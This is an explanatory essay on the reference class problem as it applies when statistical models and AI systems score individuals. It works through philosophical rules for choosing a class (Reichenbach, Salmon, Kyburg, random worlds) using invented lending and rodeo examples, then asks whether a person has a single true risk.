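# The reference class problem when AI systems make decisions about individuals

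## What the reference class problem is, and how a model chooses a class

The reference class problem is a difficulty in applying statistics to a single case. A reference class is a group whose observed rate of an outcome is used to estimate one member's probability of that outcome. Every person belongs to many groups with different rates, and the data alone do not determine which group is the right one to use. John Venn discussed the problem in the nineteenth century, and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave it its usual statement in 1949. It has since become a practical problem because lenders, courts, insurers and hospitals use statistical models and other AI systems to score individuals.

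*The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem* (Buchholz, 2023) uses a stock example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, in which a man called William Smith wants to know whether he will be alive in 15 years. Smith belongs to two groups, 40-year-old American men and heavy smokers, whose survival rates are quite different. An insurer quoting him a price needs one number. It could use the rate for 40-year-old American men who smoke heavily, if somebody has measured it, but Smith's blood pressure, his job and the ages at which his parents died would again raise the question of which group to use.

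The base rate is the share of a reference class in which the outcome occurs. If 120 of 1,000 borrowers default, the base rate is 12%. A risk estimate is the probability that a model or a person assigns to the outcome for one individual. Direct inference is the step from the base rate to the risk estimate, such as concluding that an applicant has a 12% chance of defaulting because 12% of such borrowers default. The threshold is the risk estimate at which the decision changes. A lender that refuses everyone above 10% would refuse this applicant, but would lend to her if it put her in a class with a base rate of 8%.

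Roth and Tolbert (2025) state the problem formally in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*. Let F be an outcome that either happens (1) or does not (0). An analyst can use data to measure Pr[F = 1 | e ∈ S], the rate among the members e of a class S, if S is large enough, but can never measure Pr[F = 1 | e] for one particular person e. The problem arises for e when e belongs to two classes with different rates and neither class contains the other. If one class did contain the other, there would be at least a case for preferring the smaller one. Philosophers have proposed several such rules, which the next section examines.

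### Alfred at the rodeo

Roth and Tolbert illustrate the problem with a variant of a puzzle that the philosopher Jonathan Cohen introduced in 1977. A thousand people attend a rodeo, and only 10 pay. Ten of the attendees are former Boy Scouts, and 9 of those paid. Three are Canadians, and 2 of those paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former scout in the crowd. His probability of not having paid is 0.99 as an attendee, 0.10 as a former scout, and 0.33 as a Canadian. The class that describes him best, Canadian former scouts, contains nobody else, so there is no rate to use.

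The figures in this example imply that Alfred paid, although Roth and Tolbert treat the case as open. If he had not paid, the 9 scouts and 2 Canadians who did would all be different people, because only Alfred is both a scout and a Canadian. That would make 11 payers, but there were only 10. If Alfred paid, the total is exactly 10: Alfred, eight other scouts and one other Canadian. The correct probability that he did not pay is therefore zero, which none of the three classes gives.

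If the number of payers rises to 20, the conflict returns. The counts no longer determine whether Alfred paid, and the probability that he sneaked in is 0.98 if he is classed as an attendee, 0.10 as a scout and 0.33 as a Canadian. An organiser who bills everyone more likely than not to have sneaked in would bill Alfred as an attendee but not as a scout or a Canadian. With a threshold of 0.25, the organiser would also bill him as a Canadian, but still not as a scout.

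Another option is to combine the classes instead of choosing between them. In the whole crowd, the odds of having paid are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. Among scouts they are 9 to 1, which is 441 times as high, and among Canadians 2 to 1, which is 98 times as high. If scouting and nationality are independent among payers, and also among non-payers, we can multiply the two factors, and the odds that Alfred paid come to 882 to 1. His probability of not having paid is then about 0.001. This fourth answer is far below the other three, and it depends on an assumption about Canadian scouts that nobody can check against the crowd, since Alfred is the only Canadian scout in it. Many statistical models fill gaps in their data in a similar way.

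A good overall record also doesn't show which class to use. Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed rates, overall or within a named group. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) defines predictions as calibrated on a set of cases if they add up to the number of cases in which the outcome occurs. In the example of the rodeo with 20 payers, there are three rules for estimating who did not pay. One gives everybody the rate for the whole crowd, another gives scouts and non-scouts their own group's rate, and the third does the same for Canadians and non-Canadians.

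| Rule | Estimate for Alfred | Non-payers predicted, whole crowd | Among scouts | Among Canadians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rate for all | 0.98 | 980 | 9.8 | 2.9 |
| Scouts and others | 0.10 | 980 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Canadians and others | 0.33 | 980 | 9.2 | 1.0 |
| Actual number | | 980 | 1 | 1 |

All three rules are perfectly calibrated, both on the crowd as a whole and within each set of people who received the same estimate, which is the stricter and more common test. As Höltgen observes, calibrated estimates let a user predict how many events will occur, but not which ones. An organiser can therefore use any of the three rules to estimate lost revenue, but Alfred gets a bill under one and possibly not under the others. The scout rule is wrong about Canadians, and the Canadian rule is wrong about scouts. A later section discusses whether one model can be right about many classes at once.

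### How software groups people

Using a computer does not avoid the reference class problem. Höltgen argues that every probability is the output of a prediction method in which somebody constructs an abstraction of the situation, keeping only a few facts, and a function turns that abstraction into a number. The simplest such function is a look-up table. For example, doctors told the actor Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, a number that presumably came from statistics on women with a particular genetic mutation. The reference class is explicit in a look-up table, but Höltgen notes that other doctors may use other categories.

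A reference class defined by a formula can group people who have little in common, as an early parole table shows. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes how the sociologist Ernest Burgess, working with the Illinois Parole Board in the 1920s, listed 21 factors such as age, type of offence and work history, scored each one 0 or 1, and added them up. Of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors, one committed another crime, a base rate of about 1.5%, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five, or 76%. The score did help predict reoffending, but it made the reference class "men with the same total". In the middle of the scale, two men could in principle both score ten with no favourable factor in common, and the table would give them the same risk.

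Recht also gives a short proof that ties prediction to grouping in general. A rule that may use only the recorded data must give two people with identical records the same prediction, p. Let q be the share of people with that record to whom the outcome happens. If the penalty for each prediction is its squared error, the average penalty in the group is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

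which is smallest when p = q. So the best possible prediction for a person, judged by average performance, is the base rate among people whose records look the same. The result holds for every scoring rule of the kind that statisticians call proper. Whoever decides what goes into the record has therefore already decided who counts as the same.

Hardly anyone has an exact match. Thirty yes-or-no facts allow more than a billion different records, so most possible records belong to nobody in the data, and a model has to use outcomes from people who differ from the applicant in some respects. *Is Supervised Learning Really That Different from Unsupervised?* (2025) sets out the arithmetic for several ways of doing this. A decision tree divides the possible records into regions that do not overlap, called leaves, and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in the same leaf as the new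 case. With outcomes coded 1 and 0, that average is the leaf's base rate. A tree is therefore a look-up table whose categories an algorithm chose. The k-nearest neighbours method instead averages the outcomes of the k training cases closest to the new one, so it forms a separate class for each applicant, and the measure of distance determines who is in it.

With a random forest, the class loses its sharp edge. A forest averages the predictions of many trees, each grown on a different random sample of the training data. A past borrower who lands in the applicant's leaf in most of the trees counts for a lot, and one who does so in a single tree counts for little. *Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities* (2025) accordingly describes a forest as a nearest-neighbour method with a similarity measure that adapts to the data. The idea extends a good deal further. According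 to *LGB+* (2026), a paper on economic forecasting, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues showed in 2024 that the vast majority of machine learning predictions can take the form

estimate = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ,

where each y is the outcome of one training case and each w is the weight of that case in this particular prediction. Least-squares regression fits the form, and so does gradient boosting, a widely used method that adds up many small trees. Everyone in the training data is then potentially in the applicant's reference class, to a degree. In a least-squares regression some of the weights can even be negative, so that a past borrower's default lowers the applicant's estimated risk.

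Whether neural networks avoid the reference class problem is disputed. Nobody can read a list of class members off a large network, but Roth and Tolbert hold that training one still amounts to automatically finding groups of similar people, so the problem remains. Buchholz argues that deep neural networks can overcome it in some instances. Describing people in great detail usually risks overfitting, where a model with many variables and few cases memorises its training data and then does badly on new people. Deep neural networks often escape this. In many settings they fit their training data perfectly and still predict new cases accurately, even with more recorded traits per person than there are people. Buchholz takes this to mean that a network can draw on a very detailed class and still get reliable information from it.

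Roth and Tolbert reply in a footnote that equally accurate networks frequently disagree about the same people, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. The reply seems right when the decision concerns an individual. Buchholz's standard is accuracy over many new cases, and a network may well meet it. But if a second network meets it equally well and puts the same applicant on the other side of the threshold, the lender can't use accuracy to decide whether to give her the loan.

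### What people decide before the training starts

Much of the grouping happens before any algorithm runs, through decisions that may seem routine. The most obvious of these is the choice of variables. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that an insurer that asks only for a client's age treats the client as a representative of everyone born in the same year. The resulting risk differs from the one the same client would have as a representative of men. The same problem arises in medicine, where the lists of variables are much longer. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, reports that valid methods using different risk factors can give the same individual very different risks.

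A fact that the designers left out cannot affect the estimate, however decisive it is. Recht repeats a famous example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, in which a table shows that one Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. This Friday he has a broken leg, which the table does not record. Designers often have a good reason to leave facts out. Elstner and Potthast (2026), in *Uniqueness-Aware Feature Engineering for Representing Humans in Algorithmic Decision Making*, look at systems that represent every loan or college applicant by the same set of variables. When few people have a trait, there are too few cases to estimate its effect reliably, so dropping it can make the model more accurate overall. The people who have the trait then end up in a class that ignores what matters most about them. Elstner and Potthast argue that this loss is concentrated in minority subgroups, whose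 relevant traits are most likely to be too rare to include. They have demonstrated their method only on synthetic data, but the conflict between rare traits and reliable estimates exists regardless.

The training population and period matter even when the variables stay the same. Burgess's table describes men who came before one state's parole board in the 1920s. Someone who applied it to women, or in another state, or today, would be using the same 21 factors but assuming that a different group of people resembles those men. Recht warns that populations change faster than people update their prediction rules. He contrasts technology companies, which constantly retrain their systems for this reason, with medical risk assessments, which may stay the same for decades although they stop working well within years.

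Finally, somebody has to define the outcome. Höltgen notes that even a rain forecast requires deciding how much rain counts as none and over what area, and that such decisions depend on value judgements. Outcomes for people can be defined in more ways. "Default" can mean one missed payment or a debt that the bank has written off, and "reoffending" can mean an arrest or a conviction, within one year or within five. Each definition gives the same group a different base rate and may change who is ranked as the highest risk.

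If a loan officer compares an applicant with the wrong people, the mistake affects only that officer's decisions, and a colleague may make a different one. A model assigns classes in the same way for everyone it scores, so an applicant whom its variables describe badly will get the same poor comparison at every branch that uses it.

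## Philosophers' rules for choosing a class

Philosophers have proposed several rules that a lender could use to choose a reference class. In an invented example, a lender has records of 10,000 past borrowers and refuses any applicant whose risk of default it estimates at more than 8%. The new applicant is a 24-year-old nurse, so four classes in the records are relevant to her.

| Reference class | Past borrowers | Defaults | Base rate | 95% interval |
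|---|---|---|---|---|
| All borrowers | 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 4.6% to 5.4% |
| Under 25 | 1,000 | 120 | 12% | 10% to 14% |
| Nurses | 400 | 8 | 2% | 0.9% to 3.9% |
| Nurses under 25 | 12 | 1 | 8.3% | 0.2% to 38% |

The last column shows the precision of each base rate as the range of underlying default rates reasonably compatible with the counts. The class of young nurses describes the applicant best, and at its rate of 8.3% the lender would refuse her. But that rate is based on a single default and would have been zero if that borrower had repaid.

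### Narrowness and precision

A class is narrower the more of the person's known traits it takes into account. Venn gave the example of John Smith, whose chance of living another year might be 98% as a man of 30, 90% as a resident of India and 20% as a cancer patient. Venn understood that statistics about people who share more of Smith's traits are less likely to mislead. But he also saw that nobody uses the narrowest class, because many traits are so rare that including them leaves too few cases for a stable average. He advised dropping traits one at a time until the gain in numbers no longer makes up for the loss in similarity.

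Reichenbach's rule is to use the narrowest "reference class for which suitable statistics can be compiled", as quoted in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* (Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues, 1996). Buchholz cites proofs that the narrowest class gives the most accurate predictions. But a lender has to estimate the rate for each class from past cases, and the error in the estimate grows as the class shrinks. Cutting a class to a quarter of its size roughly doubles the width of the interval around the estimate.

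Reichenbach did not specify how many cases are enough. If 12 borrowers are enough, his rule gives a rate of 8.3% and the lender refuses the loan. Otherwise, the lender can collect more data or use a broader class. To estimate a rate near 5% to within three percentage points, it would need about 200 young nurses. It has found 12 in 10,000 loans, so it would have to make about 170,000 loans to find that many. By then, the oldest loans might be of little use for judging new applicants.

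It is also unclear what may count as a class. Bacchus and colleagues give the example of Eric, a patient with jaundice, in a world where 80% of jaundiced patients have hepatitis. Eric also belongs to the narrower class of "jaundiced patients without hepatitis, plus Eric", where the rate of hepatitis is close to zero. Similarly, the lender could place the applicant among "nurses who repaid, plus this applicant" and calculate almost no risk in approving her. Some philosophers have tried to exclude classes that combine two descriptions with "or", but this also excludes useful statistics. In another example from Bacchus and colleagues, Tay-Sachs disease affects 2% of babies in two populations combined, one Jewish and one French-Canadian. If "or" classes were excluded, a doctor who knew only the combined figure couldn't use it for a baby from either population.

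### Two classes that overlap

Suppose the lender decides that 12 young nurses are too few. It can refuse the applicant as a person under 25, at 12%, or approve her as a nurse, at 2%. Neither class lies inside the other, so neither is narrower and Reichenbach's rule doesn't determine which to use. Counting traits doesn't help, because each class is defined by one trait. Choosing the class with fewer members would be arbitrary, because the number of nurses in the records may depend on where the lender has advertised.

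The lender can't deduce the missing rate from the two base rates either. Eight nurses defaulted in all, so between zero and eight of the 12 young nurses could have defaulted without changing the totals for nurses or for under-25s. The default rate among young nurses could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 67%.

Venn considered the problem aggravated when a person belongs to two classes whose statistics conflict. He imagined that living in Madeira harmed nine in ten English people and helped nine in ten people with tuberculosis, and asked what to advise an Englishman with tuberculosis. Venn thought that in practice people would assume the man's lungs mattered more than his birthplace, but this assumption relies on medical knowledge that neither statistic contains. He added that an insurer could use either statistic and be right in the long run, as long as English people with tuberculosis did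 not notice which one gave them the better price.

According to Thorn's *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, Reichenbach also thought that no formal rule could settle such cases. His only remedy was to gather more data on people who belong to both classes.

### Salmon's homogeneous class

Salmon added a criterion based on relevance, which Buchholz sets out. Within a class A, a trait C is statistically relevant to an outcome B if

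P(B | A, C) ≠ P(B | A),

that is, if learning that someone has the trait changes the probability of the outcome. The lender should divide its borrowers by every trait that it knows to be relevant, and by no others. This leads to a homogeneous class, which no further relevant trait divides into parts with different rates. Salmon recommends the broadest class of this kind. His criterion removes one defect of pure narrowness. If left-handed people default as often as everyone else, a lender doesn't have to discard most of its nurses because the applicant is left-handed.

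For the young nurse, however, the result can depend on the order in which the lender divides its borrowers. Suppose it divides by age first. Among borrowers under 25, one of the 12 nurses defaulted (8.3%), compared with 119 of the 988 others (12.0%). Chance easily explains that difference, so the lender has no evidence that occupation matters among young people. It therefore stops dividing, estimates her risk of default at 12%, and refuses her the loan.

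Now suppose the lender divides by occupation first. Among nurses, one of the 12 under 25 defaulted, against seven of the 388 older ones. Despite the large gap, the evidence that age matters among nurses is again weak, because if it made no difference, there would still be about a one in five chance that at least one of the eight defaulters was under 25. A lender that stops there estimates her risk of default at 2% and approves her.

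Each class looks homogeneous on its own, but they can't both be homogeneous, because young nurses would then have to default at both 2% and 12%. Salmon distinguished classes that are homogeneous from those that are homogeneous as far as anyone knows, and a lender can only establish that a class is of the second kind. An ordinary decision tree would divide by age first, since this reduces the squared error more than 14 times as much as dividing by occupation. With a minimum leaf size of 20, the tree would put the applicant in the 12% class.

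### Kyburg's intervals

*Objective Probability* (Kyburg, 2013) begins with a formal version of Reichenbach's rule. The user lists every class known to contain the person, along with its rate. When two classes have different rates, the user deletes the one that contains the other, or deletes both if neither contains the other. Without the row for young nurses, this procedure deletes the lender's whole table and gives no probability.

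Kyburg's remedy was to replace exact rates with intervals. Two intervals disagree if neither contains the other. Loui (2013), in *Computing Reference Classes*, describes a computer implementation of the system, whose main steps are:

1. List the classes that contain the person, with an interval for the rate in each.
2. If two intervals disagree and one class lies inside the other, reject the broader class.
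3. If two intervals disagree and neither class lies inside the other, reject both.
4. Use the tightest interval that remains.

Kyburg's rule deals well with a narrow class about which little is known. Bacchus and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a magpie called Tweety chirps. Between 70% and 80% of birds chirp, but all anyone knows about magpies is that between 0% and 99% of them do. The magpie interval contains the one for birds, so the two don't conflict, and Kyburg's rule uses the more precise one. Reichenbach's preference for the narrower class would give the almost useless range of 0% to 99%.

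For the young nurse, the intervals for under-25s and nurses disagree, so the lender rejects both classes. The interval for all borrowers disagrees with each of them, and that class is broader, so the lender rejects it too. Only the class of young nurses is left, and the 8% threshold lies well inside its interval of 0.2% to 38%.

Bacchus and colleagues object that Kyburg's system gives too little guidance to someone who has to act. In their example, 15% of people with high cholesterol get heart disease, and Fred has high cholesterol, which puts his risk at 15%. Then his doctor learns that Fred is a heavy smoker and that 9% of heavy smokers get heart disease. With no data on people who have both traits, Kyburg's system now gives a risk of anything from 0% to 100%. In Kyburg's defence, the wide interval is correct because the data don't settle the matter. A lender faced with such an interval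 could ask the applicant for more information. If it has to decide today, it needs an additional rule for cases where the interval crosses its approval threshold.

Kyburg's system can sometimes get a tighter answer from an artificial class of pairs. Each pair consists of one borrower under 25 and one nurse, both of whom defaulted or both of whom repaid. The applicant, paired with herself, belongs to this class. If the two original rates are x and y, Loui gives the share of pairs in which both people defaulted as

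g(x, y) = xy / (1 − x − y + 2xy).

The formula gives a range of about 0.1% to 0.7% when applied to the ends of the two intervals. But this conflicts with the interval for actual young nurses, 0.2% to 38%, and they are the narrower class, so the lender has to reject the pairs. If the one young nurse who defaulted had repaid, the interval for the 12 would have been 0% to 26%, which contains the interval for the pairs. The lender would then have approved the applicant with an estimated default risk of well under 1%.

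### Random worlds

Bacchus and colleagues' random-worlds method estimates risk without choosing a single class. A possible world is one way of assigning the relevant properties, such as age, occupation and default, to N people. The method treats all possible worlds as equally likely and discards those that contradict the knowledge base, a list of everything the user knows. The risk estimate is the share of the remaining worlds in which the applicant defaults. Since N is usually large but unknown, the method uses the value that this share approaches as N grows.

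Several of the earlier rules then follow as theorems. If the knowledge base contains only the fact that Eric has jaundice and the 80% rate for jaundiced patients, his probability of hepatitis is 0.8. It stays at 0.8 if the user adds that he is tall, as long as there are no statistics on tall patients. The method gives the same answer as Kyburg's for Tweety. The contrived class of "jaundiced patients without hepatitis, plus Eric" has no effect, because its low rate holds in nearly every possible world and so rules out almost none of them.

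When classes overlap, the method combines their rates. Bacchus and colleagues prove that if exactly one person belongs to both of two classes, with rates a and b, that person's probability is

ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)).

The result also holds when the overlap is small compared with the classes. This formula, known as Dempster's rule, is another way of writing Loui's formula for pairs. If both rates are 80%, it gives about 94%, since two independent pieces of evidence for the same conclusion should support it more strongly than either does alone. With rates of 12% and 2%, it gives the young nurse a risk of 0.28%, far below the rate in any of her classes.

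That figure is hard to believe, and it comes from treating 50% as the neutral rate. Because 12% is less than 50%, the applicant's youth becomes evidence under the formula that she will repay, although borrowers under 25 default almost three times as often as older ones. The same assumption appears in another example from Bacchus and colleagues, where 10% of animals are birds and 20% of birds are black. The method assigns a 50% chance of being black to every animal that isn't a bird, so an animal of unknown species has a 47% chance of being black.

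Thorn defends the same formula on different grounds, arguing that the class of pairs is more specific than either original class and so takes priority under Reichenbach's own principle. In Thorn's example, Robert lives on the third floor of a block of flats, on the south side. Car ownership is 60% among south-side residents and 40% among third-floor residents, so the formula gives Robert a 50% chance of owning a car. This is reasonable if about half of all residents own one. If only 20% do, then both facts about Robert are evidence that he has a car, and 50% is probably too low. The formula gives 50% in both cases because it uses only the rates for the two groups, not the rate for the whole building.

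The random-worlds method can do so if the knowledge base includes the overall rate. Once the lender adds the 5% default rate for all borrowers, the answer comes from the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most even distribution that fits the known rates. Here the calculation is the same as for Alfred at the rodeo, with the same independence assumption. The overall odds of default are 5 to 95. Being under 25 multiplies them by 2.59 and being a nurse multiplies them by 0.39, which gives a risk of 5.0%, so the applicant gets the loan.

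If the independence assumption were true, about 38 of the 10,000 borrowers would be young nurses, but the lender's records list only 12. The 5.0% estimate could still be right if young nurses are equally scarce among defaulters and non-defaulters, but 12 people are too few to check this. Adding the size of the class to the lender's knowledge base raises the maximum-entropy estimate to about 5.5%.

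### Borrowing from a larger class

Statisticians often handle small classes by shrinkage, which pulls the rate in a small class towards the rate in a larger one, called the parent class. A simple version adds 40 imaginary borrowers to the 12 real ones and assumes that they default at the parent's rate, p:

estimate = (1 + 40p) / (12 + 40).

The young nurse has three possible parents.

| Parent class | p | Estimate | Decision |
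|---|---|---|---|
| All borrowers | 5% | 5.8% | Approve |
| Under 25 | 12% | 11.2% | Refuse |
| Nurses | 2% | 3.5% | Approve |

The lender still has to choose a class, and that choice determines whether the applicant gets her loan. The number of imaginary borrowers, 40, is also a choice, but it matters less here. Two are enough to bring the estimate below 8% when the parent is all borrowers, but no number is enough when the parent is under-25s, because any weighted average of 8.3% and 12% is above 8%. A more complex model could use all three parents at once, but it would need an assumption about how the effects of age and occupation combine, similar to the one used to calculate the 5.0%.

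*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) quotes the philosopher Alan Hájek, who calls the prospects for theories based on the narrowest class "dim". Höltgen replies that the reference class problem isn't really a problem, because users can choose a prediction method that is calibrated on the groups they care about. That makes the totals for those groups accurate, but it doesn't settle the estimate for one person. A model could be perfectly calibrated on all borrowers, on under-25s and on nurses, and still give nurses under 25 any estimate between 0% and 67%.

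### Whether neural networks escape the problem

Buchholz uses the same criteria to argue for deep neural networks. He treats each recorded variable as a trait, so a record with thousands of variables defines a very narrow class. A large number of cases makes the data reliable. The network must also use all the traits that affect the prediction and no others, a version of Salmon's criterion that Buchholz calls predictive homogeneity. Classical model selection methods, which some legal scholars recommend for choosing a class, can't meet all these criteria when variables outnumber cases, because they either drop relevant variables or overfit.

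According to Buchholz, networks can do better because of how they learn. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error on past cases. If the network had ignored a relevant trait, he reasons, the error could fall further, so a network that reaches the minimum has used every relevant trait. The usual training method also favours solutions with small weights, which Buchholz takes to mean that it plays down or removes irrelevant traits. He supports this with experiments on double descent. As a model grows, its error on new cases first falls, then rises until the model can fit its training data perfectly, and then falls again, often to a lower level than before.

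The fact that a model has minimised its error on past cases seems to be weak evidence that it uses relevant traits. When variables outnumber cases, a model can usually fit every past outcome with variables that have nothing to do with default. Given account numbers, it could just match each number to its outcome. Small weights don't prove that a model has excluded irrelevant traits, because it can spread many small weights across them. The better argument is that, in experiments, large networks often predict new cases well, whatever traits they use.

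That finding is most convincing for tasks like image classification, Buchholz's main example, where the pixels nearly always determine the right answer, but a loan record doesn't determine whether somebody will default. Buchholz notes that networks can cope with noisy training data, but he limits his argument to predicting outcomes and sets aside assigning probabilities, which the lender needs. Since even borrowers under 25 repay 88% of the time, the most accurate yes-or-no prediction for every class in the table is that the borrower will repay. A model that predicted this for everyone would be right about 95% of past borrowers, but the lender couldn't use it to apply a threshold of 8%.

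Buchholz accepts that training may stop short of the true minimum, that slight changes to the input can cause errors in some networks, and that in many settings networks do no better than classical statistics. His argument also requires a large number of cases, even if there are more variables than cases. Adding ten million borrowers would not make the estimated rate among young nurses more precise if none of them were young nurses. A network would still give the applicant an estimate by using data from people who share only some of her traits. This amounts to choosing a parent class without anyone having to write the choice down. Roth and Tolbert likewise conclude that statistical tools can reduce the problem across many predictions but can't solve it for one individual.

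The argument also assumes that past and future cases are independent draws from the same population. Suppose the lender starts advertising at nursing colleges. The next 500 young nurses who apply may be newly qualified and have student debts, while most of the 12 in its records had been working for several years. A network could have predicted past defaults very accurately and still be wrong about the new applicants. The lender would find out only by lending to some of them and waiting to see who repaid.

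## Whether a person has a single true risk

The rules in the previous section gave the young nurse risks of default ranging from 0.28% to 12%. Better data could reveal which figure is closest to her true risk only if she has a single true risk. In 2007, the philosopher Alan Hájek separated two questions about this problem. The metaphysical question is whether any single number is the correct probability that she will default. The epistemological question is how a lender could find that number or, if there isn't one, which of the available numbers it should act on.

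If a loan applicant has a single true risk of default, two lenders who give her different figures can't both be right. If she doesn't, each lender may be right about the reference class it used, and she needs some other ground for objecting to the figure that led to her rejection.

### Four theories of probability

Hájek argues that four other theories of probability handle the reference class problem no better than frequentism, the theory that a probability is a rate in a class. Some versions of each of the four face the problem in a new form. Other versions avoid it but don't explain why anyone should use probabilities to make decisions.

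The classical theory divides the possibilities into equally likely cases and counts them. Dawid (2014) points out in *On Individual Risk* that nothing in the theory determines how to divide them. If the cases for two coin tosses are "no heads, one head, two heads", the probability of two heads is 1/3. If the order of the tosses matters, there are four cases and the probability is 1/4. Experience with coins favours 1/4, but that choice relies on observed frequencies rather than on the theory. For a loan, the risk of default is 1/2 if the cases are "repay or default" and 1/3 if they are "repay on time, repay late or default", and there is no good reason to use either division.

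In the logical theory, a probability measures how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion. A defender of the theory could say that the lender has no choice of class because it must use all its evidence. But the lender also needs a rule for turning that evidence into a number. The random-worlds method, a modern development related to the logical theory, is one such rule, and a rule that weighted the possible worlds differently could give a different number from the same evidence.

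A propensity is a physical tendency to produce an outcome. Some versions of the propensity theory assign propensities to repeatable conditions, so somebody has to decide whether the relevant condition is lending to a nurse or lending to a person under 25. Other versions assign them to single events in all their detail. That removes the choice of class, but nobody can repeat the event to measure its propensity, and in a deterministic world every such propensity would be 0 or 1.

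Subjectivists treat a probability as a person's degree of belief, measured by the odds at which that person would bet. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, summarizes a dilemma that Hájek poses for this view. If a person's beliefs only have to be consistent with one another, they may be 99% sure that the sun will explode tomorrow, provided they are 1% sure that it won't. If their beliefs also have to match known rates, they must choose which rate to match.

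The permissive version has more content than this suggests, because of a theorem that the statistician Bruno de Finetti published in 1937. A series of cases is exchangeable for someone if the order of the cases makes no difference to the probabilities that person assigns. De Finetti proved that anyone who regards an unlimited series as exchangeable, and who then learns only its long-run rate, must give each case that rate as its probability to be consistent. But in Dawid's example, the failure rate among all students is the right probability that Karl will fail an exam only until you learn that Karl is unusually bright. Deciding whom to treat as exchangeable with Karl is the reference class problem again, so Hájek's conclusion still holds.

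Hájek's own proposal is to make conditional probability basic. Textbooks usually define the probability of A given B from two unconditional probabilities:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

Hájek treats conditional probability as basic. A nurse under 25 who applies for a loan then has one probability of default given her age and another given her job, but no single probability that doesn't depend on such a condition. The two figures don't conflict, just as her distances from two different cities don't. This resolves the metaphysical question of which probability is truly hers. Hájek concedes that the epistemological question remains, since the lender still has to choose which condition to act on.

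Höltgen adds that even stating the condition doesn't determine a single probability. Hájek supposed that frequentists could supply the probability that John Smith will live to 61, given that he is a 50-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis. But different mortality tables may give different figures for such men, just as two lenders may have different default rates for young nurses.

### From group to individual and back

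Dawid sorts theories of individual risk by where they start. Some start from a group's rate and try to derive one person's risk from it. For example, an analyst can estimate the risk that a man, Sam, will die within 12 months by using the death rate among people who match him on age, sex, smoking, diet and exercise. Dawid considers this extremely useful. For the figure to be Sam's individual risk, though, a frequentist would have to make the unrealistic assumption that those variables capture everything relevant about him, and a subjectivist would have to know nothing else that sets him apart, which is also unrealistic.

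Perhaps the rate would settle as the analyst matched people on more traits. Dawid calls the value it would settle on the "deep" risk. There is little evidence that rates do settle, and such evidence would be hard to collect because fewer people match as traits are added, until only Sam is left.

An endless record of one person's results might not reveal a single true risk either. Suppose Karl resits an exam many times, and each pass makes him more confident and each failure less so. Dawid models this with an urn that starts with one red ball and one green ball. Drawing red is a pass and drawing green is a failure, and after each draw the ball goes back with another of the same colour. Karl's chance of passing is 1/2 on the first attempt and 2/3 after one pass. His pass rate eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. If it settles at 90%, that figure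 results from his early luck, and it would be odd to call it his chance on the first attempt. Dawid thinks the same may apply to criminal careers, where one offence can make the next more likely.

Reasoning from individual to group starts with a forecast for each person, from whatever source, and tests the forecasts against what happens. The easiest test is overall calibration. Where it rains every other day, a forecaster who always announces a 50% chance of rain passes. Dawid's strictest test requires the forecasts to match the observed frequencies in every subset of cases that someone could pick out using the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days. He proved that if two sets of forecasts use the same information and both pass this test, the difference between them must shrink towards zero as cases accumulate.

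This theorem is the closest anyone in the debate comes to a unique individual risk. If a tool for predicting violence puts prisoners into nine categories, and the forecaster knows only a prisoner's category, the only forecasts that pass are the actual reoffending rates in the nine categories. But the theorem concerns the long run, so the forecaster could change the figures for any finite number of people and still pass. It therefore doesn't fix any particular prisoner's risk. No procedure can guarantee forecasts that pass however the future turns out, either.

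The answer also depends on the information used. If the lender divides its borrowers under 25 by occupation, the rates for nurses and for the others still average out to 12%, so the finer figures don't refute the coarser one. In Dawid's view, someone who has the finer information should use it, but speculating about information that nobody has is pointless.

He concludes that individual risk is a deeply problematic idea that people can still use with care, and he complains that people disputing margins of error in violence prediction had largely ignored what such a risk means. He also writes that "there are no such things" as objective individual risks. That seems stronger than his arguments allow. They show that no theory he surveys can define such a risk satisfactorily, but a risk could exist without anyone being able to define or measure it.

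To assess a prisoner named Cain who is up for parole, Dawid would state the odds at which he would bet on Cain committing a violent act. Others should trust the figure only if his earlier forecasts had proved reliable when tested. Very detailed information makes such forecasts harder to validate, so he might use only a few traits. He suggests that a statute could list them, and that a prisoner could appeal on the grounds that the list left out something important about the case.

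### Patients and their doctors

Stern argues from medical data that patients have no unique risk. The main evidence is a comparison by Lemeshow and colleagues, who applied two models that predict death in intensive care to 11,320 patients. The models were about equally well calibrated and equally good at separating patients who died from those who survived. The average difference between their estimates was only one percentage point, because differences in opposite directions almost cancelled out. But the two estimates were more than 10 points apart for 39% of patients, and more than 20 points apart for about half of those. The models used 12 and 13 risk factors, with only three in common.

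Stern uses an example of six patients, three of whom will have some event, to explain the disagreement. A method puts three patients in a high-risk group, two of whom will have the event, and three in a low-risk group, one of whom will. There are three ways to choose the two high-risk patients who will have the event and three ways to choose the one who won't, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 possible divisions. All nine are equally accurate by the usual measures, yet no patient is in the same group every time. A patient who will have the event is in the high-risk group in six of the nine divisions, and a patient who won't is there in three.

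This establishes that good overall performance doesn't single out one way of distributing risk, but a true risk could still exist, since two poor thermometers can disagree about a real temperature. Stern also argues that a longer list of risk factors spreads patients over a wider range of estimates without making any of them the "true" one. A model that used all 22 factors from the two intensive-care models would just add a third estimate. Stern therefore regards such models as tools for sorting populations. Researchers who found only a moderate correlation (0.55) between two breast cancer risk estimates for 491 women suggested that giving women both might be the best option.

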